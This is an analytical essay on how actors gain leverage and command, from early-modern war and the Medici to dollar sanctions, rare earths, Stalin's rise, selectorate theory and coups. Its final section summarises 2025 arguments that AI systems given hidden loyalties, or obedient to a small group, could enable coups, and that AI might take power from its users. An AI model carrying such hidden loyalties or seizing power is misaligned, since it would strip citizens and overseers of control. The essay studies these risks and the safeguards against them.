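Hoffman then adds learning by doing. Soldiers and gunmakers improve their weapons by using them, so each unit of effort may produce a useful improvement. If the probability were 2 per cent per unit, the pair of rulers with low costs would have about a 64 per cent chance of at least one improvement from a war. The pair with high costs would have about an 18 per cent chance, and the unequal pair would learn nothing.

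Fast improvement therefore needs rulers who fight often, spend heavily on war, use gunpowder rather than older weapons, and can copy what works, including from their enemies. Hoffman thinks that only Western Europe met all four conditions without a break from about 1400. Eighteenth-century India had plenty of wars, but its rulers found it hard to raise taxes. Japan stopped fighting once the Tokugawa shoguns had united it. China was at war about as often as France, but mostly against nomads on horseback, who had no walls to bombard and were hard to hit with early guns. Hoffman adds in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015) that Chinese taxes were low and that the threat from nomads drew money away from the navy.

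Wealth doesn't appear in the formulas, though it can lower c, since a rich population may be easier to tax. Two poor kings who can tax their subjects and badly want the same province will learn more about guns than a rich emperor whom nobody dares to fight. Many of these kings wanted glory more than influence over later events, but their wars left their successors with weapons they could use to conquer other continents.

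Hoffman's model works best for the period before factories. *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, a History News Network interview with him, puts the share of the globe that Europeans conquered between 1492 and 1914 at 84 per cent. But the historian Daniel Headrick puts the share under European control in 1800 at only 35 per cent, so more than half of the total came later, in the age of steamships and mass-produced rifles. And in the Americas, disease had killed a large part of the population that might have resisted. The tournament explains why Europeans had better guns in 1750, but industry probably explains much of their later expansion.

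### China's share today

China produced about 28 per cent of the world's manufacturing value added in 2024 and the United States about 17 per cent, according to the World Bank. Value added is the value of what factories make minus the cost of the inputs they buy. The trade economist Richard Baldwin measured total factory sales instead and put China's share at 35 per cent in 2020. By either measure, China's share is larger than Britain's ever was.

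China has turned part of this lead into arms. It builds more than half of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage, and the Pentagon describes the Chinese navy as the largest in the world by number of ships, though American warships are on average much bigger. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated 2024 military spending at $314 billion for China and $997 billion for the United States. China pays less for soldiers and ships, so the real gap is smaller, but it still spends a modest share of what it could.

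The effect of all this on China's influence over other governments is harder to trace. Leaving aside its controls on rare-earth metals, the clearest case may be the war in Ukraine. American officials said in 2024 that China had supplied nearly 70 per cent of Russia's imported machine tools in the last quarter of 2023, and about 90 per cent of its imported microelectronics in 2023 as a whole. So without entering the war, China affected how many missiles and tanks Russia could make. Ukraine's drone makers also relied heavily on Chinese parts, which gave Beijing some influence over both armies.

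China's economic pressure on Australia failed. After the Australian government called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19 in 2020, China put heavy tariffs on Australian barley and wine and stopped buying most of its coal. Australia didn't withdraw the call. The next year it agreed to build nuclear-powered submarines with the United States and Britain, and by the end of 2024 China had dropped nearly all the restrictions. Australian farmers and mining companies had found other buyers for much of their barley and coal. China never restricted iron ore, Australia's most valuable export, because Chinese steel mills couldn't easily replace it.

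## Chokepoints and go-betweens in networks

The sociologist Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, gave a rule that helps explain why China's trade restrictions failed to move Australia. A's power over B equals B's dependence on A:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

B depends more on A when B wants what A can provide more, and less when B can get it elsewhere more easily. A's size isn't part of the rule. A ferryman with one boat can have power over a rich merchant whose wine has to cross the river. He loses that power when somebody builds a bridge, even though he still has the boat. Until then, the ferry is a chokepoint, a point in a network that others must pass through and cannot easily replace.

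Emerson put no limit on what someone can ask of a person who depends on them. He wrote that someone who depends on a friend for love and respect may follow that friend into crime. If he is right, an actor who controls one indispensable thing can influence people on many matters, but only the people who need that thing. This is hard to reconcile with Baldwin's view that political resources convert poorly from one field to another. But Emerson also gave an example in which influence is limited. A dean can make a professor hand in his grades on time but can't make him polish the dean's car, because the other professors would side with their colleague.

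He thought unequal relations were unstable. The weaker party can learn to care less about what the stronger party provides, find another source, join with others who are equally dependent, or offer the stronger party something it values, such as status. When the stronger party uses its power, the weaker party has more reason to try all of these. If a ferryman doubles his fare, for example, his passengers have more reason to support building a bridge.

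### Counting the paths

Network researchers have a measure for how often an actor lies between others, called betweenness. For each pair of other actors, one finds the shortest paths that connect them and works out what fraction of those paths pass through the actor in question. The actor's betweenness is the sum of these fractions:

B(v) = Σ g(s, t, v) / g(s, t)

Here g(s, t) is the number of shortest paths between actors s and t, and g(s, t, v) is the number of those that pass through v. Dividing the sum by the number of pairs gives a share.

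Suppose four merchants all know one broker but don't know each other. The shortest path between each of the six pairs of merchants goes through the broker, whose betweenness score is therefore 6. If two of the merchants meet, the broker's score drops to 5. If instead a second broker arrives who knows all four merchants, each pair has two equally short paths, and each broker scores 3. LibreTexts' *Betweenness Centrality* gives a similar example, in which a professor with posts in two departments can send a request to the chancellor through either one and so depends less on each.

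Betweenness therefore captures the part of Emerson's rule that concerns alternatives, though it assumes that people always take the shortest route. It leaves out how badly they want to reach each other. Because it counts every pair equally, a broker between merchants who have nothing to trade would score as high as one in the same position between merchants with much to trade.

### The Medici and a richer family

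Cosimo de' Medici became the leading man in Florence in 1434, and his family dominated the city for three centuries. His clan was rich, with 199,672 florins in the tax records of 1427, but the rival Strozzi clan had 296,250.

The textbook explanation is that the Medici were better placed. For a small network of families linked by marriage, *a foray into network analysis* (2018) gives the Medici a betweenness of 47.5, the Guadagni 23.2, the Albizzi 19.3 and the Strozzi 9.3. The 14 other connected families form 91 pairs, so the Medici had about 52 per cent of the maximum possible score and the Strozzi about 10 per cent. In *Power in Networks*, Holler and Rupp (2021) applied a different measure to 15 families and also found that the Medici stood out.

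But a high score can't be the whole explanation, because that network contains only marriages among a small group of families, and standing between two families doesn't by itself win the support of either.

*Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434* (Padgett and Ansell, 1993) maps marriages, business dealings, loans and friendships among 92 leading families. The Medici's supporters had ties to the Medici but very few to one another, like the spokes of a wheel. On an index that reaches 1 when every path runs through a single member, marriages within the Medici party scored 0.36, and marriages among their opponents, whom historians call the oligarchs, scored 0.18. Business ties scored 0.43 within the Medici party and 0.20 among the oligarchs.

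The Medici also kept two kinds of supporter apart. They married into old families from other parts of the city and did business with newly risen families in their own quarter, but almost never did both with the same family. The old families despised the new ones and seldom met them, so the two groups could act together only if the Medici arranged it.

In September 1434 Cosimo was in exile in Venice, and Rinaldo degli Albizzi, who led the oligarchs, told his supporters to bring armed men to a square to seize the government. Only some came, and they looked around, conferred, and began to drift away. The Medici's supporters turned out promptly to defend the city hall, and the government soon recalled Cosimo and exiled his enemies. The oligarchs had many more ties among themselves than the Medici party did, but this also meant that several families of equal standing could each claim to lead,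 and that every member had others to consult.

The position was useful in politics as well as in street fighting. The Medici's mixed following often held the deciding votes in the legislature and could block the oligarchs' plans. Ninety per cent of the new families that did business with the Medici became active supporters. Cosimo's bank lent heavily to the city during its wars, probably at a profit, and the loans made him look like the city's financial saviour.

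By Emerson's reasoning, the supporters should have found alternatives to the Medici, either by marrying each other or because the oligarchs courted them. Padgett and Ansell trace the lack of alternatives to a workers' revolt in 1378. After the ruling families regained control, they refused to marry into old families that had sided with the rebels, and they later rejected the new families too. These refusals left the Medici nearly alone in having ties on both sides.

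The Medici had the pope's banking business, which gave them money they could move quickly, and this may have mattered more than the shape of their party. Padgett and Ansell reply that the Alberti family had held the same business before and still ended up in exile, which is a fair point but only one case. The wheel shape may also come partly from the sources. The historian Dale Kent identified the Medici's followers mainly from letters to and from the Medici, and the oligarchs from lists of exiles. A list drawn from one family's letters tends to contain people with ties to that family.

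### What marriage records can't show about Cosimo

A family's marriage records would look much the same whether it had designed such a party or its neighbours had snubbed it, so network data can show that the Medici had a useful position, but not whether they had wanted it.

Padgett and Ansell think Cosimo planned very little of the Medici network. His father had kept out of politics and tried to get the family back into respectable society. The Medici married outside their own quarter because the leading families nearby wouldn't marry them. The earliest evidence that the Medici coordinated to influence elections dates from 1427, when much of the network already existed.

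The timing of the later marriages looks more deliberate. All four of the Medici marriages that Padgett and Ansell date to 1430–34 were with families in Santo Spirito, a quarter that the oligarchs had neglected. Perhaps by then the Medici had noticed the advantage their position gave them. Cosimo's own words offer little evidence, since he hardly ever spoke in public, and when Neri Capponi, another leading Florentine, asked him to speak clearly, Cosimo told him to learn his language.

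If Padgett and Ansell are right, the case counts a little against the idea that positions of broad leverage go to the people who seek them, because the Medici were seeking acceptance for most of this period. But they seem to have been quick to use their position once they had it, and a family less focused on outcomes might have wasted it.

### Watching payments and stopping them

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman applied similar reasoning to states in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks for money and data tend to grow around a few hubs, because new users want to join where most others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

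Dollar payments allow both. Suppose a Brazilian importer pays a Vietnamese exporter in dollars. Their banks may have no dealings with each other, but each probably has an account with a large bank in New York, or with a bank that does, and the money moves between those accounts. The payment falls under American law even though neither the buyer nor the seller is American. Banks mostly send each other payment instructions through SWIFT, a messaging cooperative in Belgium that connects more than 11,000 institutions.

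After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States Treasury used subpoenas to get SWIFT's records and traced the money of suspected terrorists. The public learned of this only in 2006. Cutting banks off from SWIFT came later and was much more visible. In 2012, after heavy American pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, as a new European Union rule required. By 2013 Iran was exporting less than half as much crude oil as in 2011. A European oil embargo and American threats against other buyers also contributed, so we can't attribute the whole fall to the disconnection.

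Foreign companies obey US sanctions because they have something to lose. BNP Paribas, a French bank, agreed in 2014 to pay almost $9 billion for handling dollar payments connected with Sudan, Iran and Cuba. Refusing would have risked its access to dollars, which a large international bank can hardly do business without.

The two uses can conflict, because a bank that has been shut out no longer sends messages to read. Both also depend on the state's own institutions. Belgium is home to SWIFT but has gained little influence from it, because it lacks America's sanctions agencies and large financial market. Banks built the system for their own convenience, and American officials, like Cosimo, learned what they could do with their position only after they had it.

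### How much a threat can buy

The economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger put such threats into a model in *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2023). A powerful country demands that a foreign firm or government do something costly, and threatens to cut off goods or services if it doesn't. The target gives in only if

cost of complying ≤ value with the supplies − value without them

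A powerful country gains leverage by combining threats. Suppose losing American software would cost a firm 5 and losing American banks would cost it 8. The software companies alone could extract a concession worth at most 5. If losing both would cost the firm 13, a government that coordinates the two threats can demand a concession worth up to 13 on a single issue, even one unrelated to software or banking.

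In the model, a chokepoint gives influence over many matters, since its holder can demand anything the target is able to do. But the target's potential loss limits the total cost of the demands it will accept. A firm that stands to lose 13 might accept one demand costing 12 or six costing 2 each, but it won't accept both.

The size of the budget depends largely on substitutes. Economists often describe a buyer who uses several suppliers with the price index

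P = (Σ a(i) p(i)^(1−σ))^(1/(1−σ))

where p(i) is supplier i's price, a(i) reflects how much the buyer likes its product, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which is higher when the buyer can replace one supplier's goods with another's more easily. A supplier's share of the buyer's spending is its own term divided by the whole sum. If the buyer loses suppliers with a combined share s, the sum shrinks to 1 − s of what it was. As long as the others keep their prices the same and σ is above 1, the index rises by the factor

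(1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1))

| Share of spending lost | Factor when σ = 5 | Factor when σ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 1.19 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 1.50 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 1.78 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 3.16 | 100 |

Losing 90% of its suppliers raises a buyer's costs by less than 80% when substitutes are good, but multiplies them by ten when substitutes are poor.

Reducing a supplier's share matters most when that share is close to 100 per cent. With σ at 2, a buyer who reduces a dominant supplier's share from 90 to 80 per cent halves the factor, from 10 to 5. Reducing it from 20 to 10 per cent only lowers the factor from 1.25 to 1.11. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger conclude from this in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2024) that countries can gain a good deal of safety from modest diversification, provided they diversify in the few sectors that a great power almost completely controls. They estimate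 that American power of this kind rests mainly on finance, and Chinese power mainly on manufacturing.

But a single value of σ does not account for time. A factory may have no alternative supplier this month and five in ten years, so a chokepoint that is very strong in a short dispute can be weak in a long one.

### A machine that one company makes

ASML, a company in the Netherlands (population 18 million), is the only commercial maker of the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on computer chips. By market share, its position looks like an almost perfect chokepoint.

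The Dutch government has limited freedom to use ASML's position as leverage. ASML's light sources come from its subsidiary in San Diego, and its mirrors come from Zeiss in Germany. The United States can therefore put pressure on ASML, which can put pressure on chipmakers. In 2019, after American lobbying, the Dutch government did not renew a licence to ship one of ASML's advanced machines to a Chinese customer. It later restricted some older models as well, and the United States imposed broad controls of its own on chip-making equipment in October 2022.

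The controls were meant to keep China's chip industry behind and have been used for little else. That may be partly because the Netherlands, once it had withheld its best machines, could no longer threaten to withhold them, although it could still threaten to stop servicing older ones or offer to lift the ban. ASML also stood to lose sales, since China provided more than a third of them in 2024.

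China began looking for substitutes at once, but the search has been slow. In 2023 the Chinese company Huawei sold a phone with a fairly advanced chip, which its supplier had made on older machines by exposing each layer several times. This method costs more and wastes more chips. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype machine that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more likely. ASML needed almost two decades to get from a prototype to chips that people could buy.

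### Magnets worth less than the floor mats

Rare earths are seventeen metals, several of which are used in the strong magnets in electric motors, missiles and wind turbines. The International Energy Agency estimated that in 2024 China refined about 91 per cent of the world's rare earths and made about 94 per cent of the main type of permanent magnet.

In April 2025, China responded to new American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Its magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week, and Suzuki stopped making one of its small cars. The magnets in a car usually cost well under 1 per cent of its price, but a motor designed around a magnet doesn't run without it. If carmakers could have used a little more of something else instead, even a tenfold increase in the price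 of magnets would barely have mattered to them.

The threat led the United States, in talks that June, to withdraw its restrictions on exports of chip-design software and other goods to China, and China agreed to speed up licences. On 9 October China announced much wider rules that would require a Chinese licence for some foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. President Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff, and at the end of the month he and Xi Jinping reached a truce. China suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026 but kept the April licensing system. The United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export controls to the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, and cut one of its tariffs.

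So China used its control of a few metals to change American policy on matters as different as chips and tariffs. But these were all economic disputes, and most concerned measures that the United States had only recently imposed. There is less sign that China can use the metals to change a government's policy on security. In November 2025 the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify a military response from Japan. China put economic pressure on Japan, and in January 2026 it banned exports of goods with military uses to Japanese military users, but Takaichi refused to withdraw the remark.

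Japan had already faced a stoppage in 2010, when Chinese shipments of rare earths to the country stopped during a dispute over a fishing boat and world prices soared. Japan then helped finance Lynas, an Australian mining company, and over the next decade or so reduced China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90 per cent to about 60. By the formula above, with σ at 2, that would cut the damage from a complete stoppage from a factor of 10 to a factor of 2.5. Molycorp, which had reopened the main American mine, went bankrupt in 2015 after prices fell.

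A supplier with most of the market can therefore recover its position by selling cheaply for a few years. In July 2025, the American government tried to prevent this by guaranteeing a minimum price for ten years to MP Materials, which now runs the same mine. The company's new magnet factory was due to start work in 2028.

### Why the dollar is harder to replace

The dollar has served more purposes than either magnets or chip machines. American governments have used it against terrorists, drug traffickers, nuclear programmes, human-rights abusers and even officials of the International Criminal Court. So far it seems the clearest case of a chokepoint that gives influence over many matters, because nearly every large business needs it. That influence still has limits. Russia went on fighting in Ukraine after Western governments in 2022 froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves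 and cut several Russian banks off from SWIFT.

Two decades of such use have produced surprisingly weak substitutes. In 2019 Britain, France and Germany set up a company called INSTEX so that European firms could trade with Iran without dollars. It completed one transaction and closed in 2023. Firms that sold to the United States did not want to risk that business for a few sales to Iran.

China has done better with its own system for yuan payments, which handled about 175 trillion yuan in 2024, some 43 per cent more than the year before. Russia and China now settle most of their trade in their own currencies. Yet in April 2025 the dollar was still on one side of about 89 per cent of foreign-exchange trades, according to the Bank for International Settlements. When the United States threatened in December 2023 to cut off foreign banks that helped Russia's arms industry, several Chinese banks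 delayed or refused payments from Russia, even in yuan, because they needed dollars for their other customers.

Unlike a mine, a payment system is of little use when it has few members, so people keep using the dollar because others do. For the same reason, a decline could be fast once it began. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger point out that each country that moves away from a shared system makes it less valuable to those that remain, giving them more reason to leave too. They regard the result as wasteful because everyone ends up with worse systems than the one they abandoned.

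The holder of a chokepoint therefore has to choose between using it now and keeping it for later. A government that wanted to rely on the dollar in thirty years would have good reason to use it sparingly as a threat. But a president who will leave office in four years gets the benefit of each threat, while most of the harm falls on his successors.

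## How actors gain command of organisations and states

An American president can threaten to cut a foreign bank off from dollars because Treasury officials will carry out his order. He gained that command by winning an election, but people also come to run states and organisations because a superior appoints them, a small group of supporters backs them, or they seize control by force. Many careers combine these routes. Stalin belonged to a party that had seized a state, rose within it by appointment, and survived his first crisis because two allies spoke up for him.

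### Stalin's office job

The Soviet Communist Party made Stalin its General Secretary on 3 April 1922. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Appointment of Stalin as General Secretary* says the party created the post to tidy up its administration, supervise staffing and enforce decisions. It wasn't obviously the top job, and Archontology's *USSR* notes that the party had no legally defined head. Boris Souvarine, an early French communist and later biographer of Stalin, wrote that earlier secretaries had handled the mail, filed documents and sent circulars without challenging the party's leaders.

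Stalin's staff also decided where party members worked. In the year before the congress of April 1923 they made more than 10,000 assignments, nearly half of them to responsible posts. These included the secretaries who ran the party in each province, the heads of their departments and the instructors who inspected them. Party members in a province were supposed to elect their own secretary, but the centre often "recommended" one. Yevgeny Preobrazhensky, a leading party economist, complained in 1923 that about 30 per cent of provincial secretaries had got their jobs this way.

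The historian Robert Daniels used the term "circular flow of power" for the way such appointments could win votes. The General Secretary helped choose the provincial secretaries, who had a large say in which delegates went to the party congress. The congress elected the Central Committee, and the Central Committee chose the General Secretary. The committee grew from 27 full members in 1922 to 63 in 1925, which opened many new seats for friendly provincial secretaries.

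A general secretary doesn't have to replace everyone for this to work. Suppose that each year he replaces 10 per cent of the original delegates who are still in place, that his appointees back him four times out of five, and that the remaining delegates split evenly. After three years he has replaced about 27 per cent of them, and his expected share of the vote is

0.27 × 0.8 + 0.73 × 0.5 ≈ 0.58

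At the Soviet Communist Party's congress of December 1925, Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev challenged Stalin, their former ally, and lost by 559 votes to 65. Nearly all their support came from Leningrad, where Zinoviev controlled appointments. Within weeks the party leadership had sent Sergei Kirov to take over the city's party organisation. The Leningrad vote is good evidence that whoever controlled appointments usually got the delegates, but that control alone probably doesn't explain a 90 per cent majority.

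Harris (2009), in *Stalin as General Secretary*, says that historians have described the sources of Stalin's power far more often than they have studied them. He doubts that Stalin packed the party with personal followers, because the Secretariat had too many jobs to fill and too little time to vet candidates. Harris argues that provincial secretaries supported Stalin mainly because he protected their jobs. They were constantly feuding with local rivals, and the freer party elections that Stalin's opponents were calling for might have cost them their posts.

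In both accounts the office was a source of power, but they differ on how long Stalin's support was likely to last. Followers who owed him their careers might have stayed loyal when his policies began to hurt them, while people who backed him for protection had less reason to. Rees reports a story from the émigré historian Boris Nicolaevsky that discontented delegates at the 1934 congress sounded out opinion on replacing Stalin as General Secretary. The story may be false, but according to Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin's successor, the police later arrested and shot 98 of the 139 people that congress elected to the Central Committee as full or candidate members. Stalin evidently didn't think a decade of appointments had made the party safe for him, which fits Harris's account better.

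Stalin also needed allies to keep his post as general secretary in 1924. Lenin had left a letter urging the party to remove him, and when the leaders read it after Lenin's death, Zinoviev and Kamenev argued for keeping Stalin because they feared Leon Trotsky more.

It is hard to say whether Stalin wanted the post because he foresaw what he could do with it. *Revolution and Politics in Russia* describes him as accumulating great power before he became famous. Khrushchev told the 1956 congress that 99 per cent of those present had known very little about Stalin before 1924. His better-known rivals seem to have thought the job was dull, so he faced less competition for it than he would have for a position everyone knew was powerful.

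### Whose support a ruler has to buy

In 1924 Stalin still needed the support of Zinoviev and Kamenev. In *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (2001), Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues built a general theory of politics on this kind of dependence. The selectorate is everyone who could become one of the ruler's essential supporters. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support keeps the ruler in office. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate for his successor was 197 barons and the pope. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq every adult could vote, but the winning coalition was roughly the Republican Guard and Saddam's clan.

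A ruler can reward supporters privately, with cash, contracts or permission to steal, or can spend on public goods such as clean water and honest courts, which benefit everybody. Suppose he has revenue of 1,000, and spending all of it on clean water would be worth 1 to each citizen. If he divided the money among ten supporters instead, each would get 100 and would much prefer the cash. With 5,000 supporters, each would get only 0.2 and would prefer the water, so a ruler who wants their support has reason to provide it even if he doesn't care about anyone's health.

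The size of the selectorate, S, affects how cheaply he can keep his supporters loyal. A supporter who defects to a rival can't be sure of a place in the new coalition, because the rival also needs only W people and can choose them from S. If the rival would divide the whole revenue among his own coalition, and everyone in the selectorate has an equal chance of joining it, a defector can expect

(W/S) × (R/W) = R/S

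In a junta with ten essential members and a selectorate of 20 officers, the ruler has to spend 50 on each member's loyalty, or 500 in total. If he still needs ten people but could replace them from a selectorate of 10,000, he has to spend only 0.1 on each and can keep almost everything. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that a leader who only wants to stay in office would choose a small coalition and a large selectorate, which an autocracy with universal suffrage and rigged elections provides. They think the Soviet Union worked like this, because almost any citizen had a tiny chance of rising and the leaders could easily replace anyone disloyal.

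Much the same reasoning seems to apply to companies. The chief executive of a firm with scattered shareholders needs the support of the board and a few large funds. A founder whose shares carry extra votes may need nobody's support. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, has most of the votes at Meta but owns well under a fifth of the shares.

If the theory is right, two people with the same title can differ greatly in how much influence they can use as they choose. A prime minister with a large coalition may control a huge budget but have to spend nearly all of it on what voters want. A dictator with a smaller budget can put most of it into whatever he cares about, such as palaces or a plan for the next century. King Leopold II needed parliament's support for what he did in Belgium, but in the Congo he relied on a small armed force and ran the colony for his own profit.

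The statistical evidence is weaker than the arithmetic. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone, 2006) reanalysed the tests in the theorists' later book. The theorists had estimated the size of winning coalitions partly from a standard democracy score, so they needed to show that coalition size mattered apart from democracy. But they controlled only for the part of democracy that coalition and selectorate size did not predict, which credited coalition size with everything that it and democracy explained jointly. They reported that larger coalitions went with more government spending, with a coefficient of 2.32. When Clarke and Stone controlled properly for democracy and income, the coefficient became −4.47, so larger coalitions went with less spending, and most of the other important findings disappeared.

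The theory's authors later accepted the criticism of their method but maintained that coalition size still predicts what governments provide. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* makes a different criticism, that the two central concepts may not mean much in dictatorships with no working rules for replacing the ruler. Stalin's winning coalition in 1937, for example, would be hard to list because he was having many of its likely members shot. The theory still explains well why rulers reward the people who could remove them, but nobody has shown that coalition size explains the other differences between democracies and dictatorships.

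### What officers expect of one another

Dictators have good reason to watch their own supporters. Milan Svolik, a political scientist, collected data on how authoritarian leaders lost power between 1946 and 2008. About a third of them died in office or left under some constitutional rule. For 303 of the others he could establish what happened:

| How the leader fell | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
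| Coup by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

The table counts leaders rather than years in power, so a country with ten coups in twenty years affects the totals far more than one where a single dictator ruled for forty. Even so, insiders removed more than three times as many of these leaders as uprisings and public pressure combined.

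A coup usually begins with a small part of the army, and the rest must quickly decide whom to obey. The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and interviewed officers in Ghana who had taken part in several. According to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, Orbach's (2017) review of Singh's book, most of these officers said that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They tried to join the side that would win, which depended on what the other officers would do.

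Suppose an officer values being on the winning side at 10 and on the losing side at −10. He also mildly prefers the present government, so staying loyal is worth an extra 2 to him. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability q, he joins it when

10q − 10(1 − q) > 10(1 − q) − 10q + 2

This simplifies to q > 0.55. An army whose officers would rather keep the government may therefore overthrow it if each officer thinks the others are slightly more likely than not to go along with a coup. It will defend the government if each expects the others to do so.

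This is why coup plotters hurry to a broadcasting station and announce that they have already won. Singh told WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook* that such claims are usually premature and meant to create self-fulfilling expectations. He also found that coups led by senior generals succeed more often, because generals can more easily convince other officers that the outcome is settled. In the Soviet coup of 1991, the plotters had much stronger forces, but Boris Yeltsin's supporters spread word that troops were deserting them. The plotters came to doubt that their soldiers would obey and called off their attack on the parliament.

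Orbach accepts most of this but thinks Singh dismisses ideology too quickly, partly because seven of his eight detailed cases come from Ghana. When young Japanese officers occupied central Tokyo in February 1936, some senior generals sympathised with them until the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down. Few officers would defy a man they considered divine. In the sum above, if loyalty were worth an extra 20 instead of 2, q would have to be more than 1, so no rumour could persuade the officer to join. Singh's account works where officers care much more about being on the winning side than about which side wins, which may describe many coups in Ghana fairly well but doesn't describe Japan in 1936.

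In the Turkish coup attempt of 2016, the rebels took a major television station and broadcast their claim, much as Singh would have advised. President Erdoğan then spoke to the country through an iPhone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. He ended up with more power than before the attempt. This seems to be common. Timoneda studied dictatorships in 114 countries over the period 1946 to 2010 and found that dictators' personal power tends to grow quickly after a failed coup. The ruler learns from the attempt which of his colleagues are dangerous and has an excuse to get rid of them.

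Success often doesn't last either. Military regimes have tended to fall sooner than other kinds of autocracy, even though their leaders command the army. One reason may be that an officer who takes power in a coup shows other officers that they could do the same.

### Who enters the contest

Coups attract people willing to risk execution for power, but elections and promotions also depend on who puts themselves forward. Some economists expected democracies to attract less able politicians, because capable people give up better careers to enter politics. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues tested this in *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), using records on the whole population of Sweden, including more than 200,000 people who stood for municipal or national office between 1982 and 2010, about 50,000 of whom won.

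Sweden required nearly all young men to take military tests, so the researchers had scores for intelligence and leadership from around the age of 18 for men born between 1951 and 1980. They also worked out an earnings score for both sexes, which compares a person's income with that of similar people of the same age, education and line of work. In standard deviations above the population average, the scores were:

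| Office | Intelligence | Earnings score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stood for municipal council, not elected | Slightly above average | 0.19 |
| Elected to municipal council | Higher | 0.58 |
| Mayor | 0.68 | About 1 |
| Member of parliament | 0.84 | 1.4 |

The average member of parliament scored higher on intelligence than roughly 80 per cent of Swedish men. Mayors scored about as well as the chief executives of companies with 25 to 250 employees, though doctors scored higher on intelligence than either group.

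In Sweden, ability seems to have mattered a good deal more than background. Elected politicians scored well above their own siblings, by 70 to 78 per cent of the gap between the politicians and the general population, so the better schooling and connections that privileged families can give their children seem unlikely to explain most of the pattern. The incomes of the politicians' fathers were also distributed almost exactly like those of the whole country.

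The result may not hold outside Sweden, where democracy has been stable for a century, parties decide who gets a good place on the ballot, and candidates need hardly any money. The study also doesn't measure how much anyone wanted power, though Dal Bó and colleagues cite research suggesting that Swedes enter politics mainly because they are interested in policy and enjoy mixing with others who share that interest. Interest in policy is close to the motive of an outcome-driven actor, while enjoying the company is closer to the bell-founder's love of her workshop.

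Better evidence on whether wanting power helps people gain it comes from business. The psychologists David McClelland and Richard Boyatzis (1982) followed managers at the American telephone company AT&T who had written short stories when they joined. Researchers scored the stories for themes such as power and friendship. In non-technical jobs, managers whose stories showed a fairly strong interest in power, self-restraint and little concern about being liked tended to have risen further after 16 years. Ruthlessness seems to help less. Cameron Anderson and colleagues (2020) measured students' personalities and checked on their careers about 14 years later. The selfish and aggressive students had gained no more power at work than the others, apparently because their bad relations with colleagues cancelled out what they gained through intimidation.

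These are small pieces of evidence from one country, but even a slight advantage could matter in a tall hierarchy. Suppose 5 per cent of recruits badly want power and are twice as likely as everyone else to win each promotion. They would hold about 10 per cent of posts after one promotion, 30 per cent after three and 63 per cent after five. People who want power might therefore be unusual in a town council and common at the top of a large army. Most organisations also rarely promote anyone who refuses to be considered.

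### Soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse

Wolfgang Kapp and a group of army officers took over Berlin in March 1920, and the elected government fled. Officials would not follow Kapp's orders, the central bank would not give him money, and workers across Germany went on strike. He gave up after four days. However someone gains power, they normally need soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to produce taxable income, and all these people can refuse.

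According to two arguments published in 2025, artificial intelligence could weaken this limit. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider how a small group could use AI to seize a state. Davidson also discussed this danger on AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader could use systems built to obey him in place of people who might refuse. Someone who helps develop the systems might also give them a hidden loyalty, which would persist after an army or ministry started using them. Or a few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan and carry out a takeover with skill that others could not match.

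In the terms of selectorate theory, machines would shrink the winning coalition, perhaps to one person. Human commanders also have to guess what the others will do, whereas a thousand copies of one AI system would probably all do the same thing. That would help a plotter if the copies obeyed him. He would fail if their developers had trained them to reject illegal orders, because he could not win over a few waverers and hope that the rest would follow. AI could therefore make refusal more reliable than it has ever been, and Davidson and his co-authors propose training systems to obey the law and checking them for hidden loyalties. But the people who would have to order these safeguards may include those most tempted to leave them out.

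A plotter would also be relying on machines that he might not understand. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* points out that he could hardly use people to supervise the systems, since most people would oppose what he was doing. If the systems had aims of their own, he would have made it easy for them to take power from him. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but everyone else would face it too. A stronger objection to the scenario is that armies and ministries would have to hand over much of their work to machines before anyone had made those machines safe from capture, and that rival groups would presumably have capable systems too.

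In the second argument, people lose influence without anyone plotting to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and markets serve people partly because they need them. Workers earn about 60 per cent of American national income, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. Governments educate people and listen to them partly because they want taxes and recruits. If machines did most of the work, firms that kept people in charge would lose to firms that didn't, and governments would come under similar pressure from rival states. Wages would shrink, and people would have less influence as buyers and taxpayers. Companies that gained from this could use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which would make the change harder to reverse.

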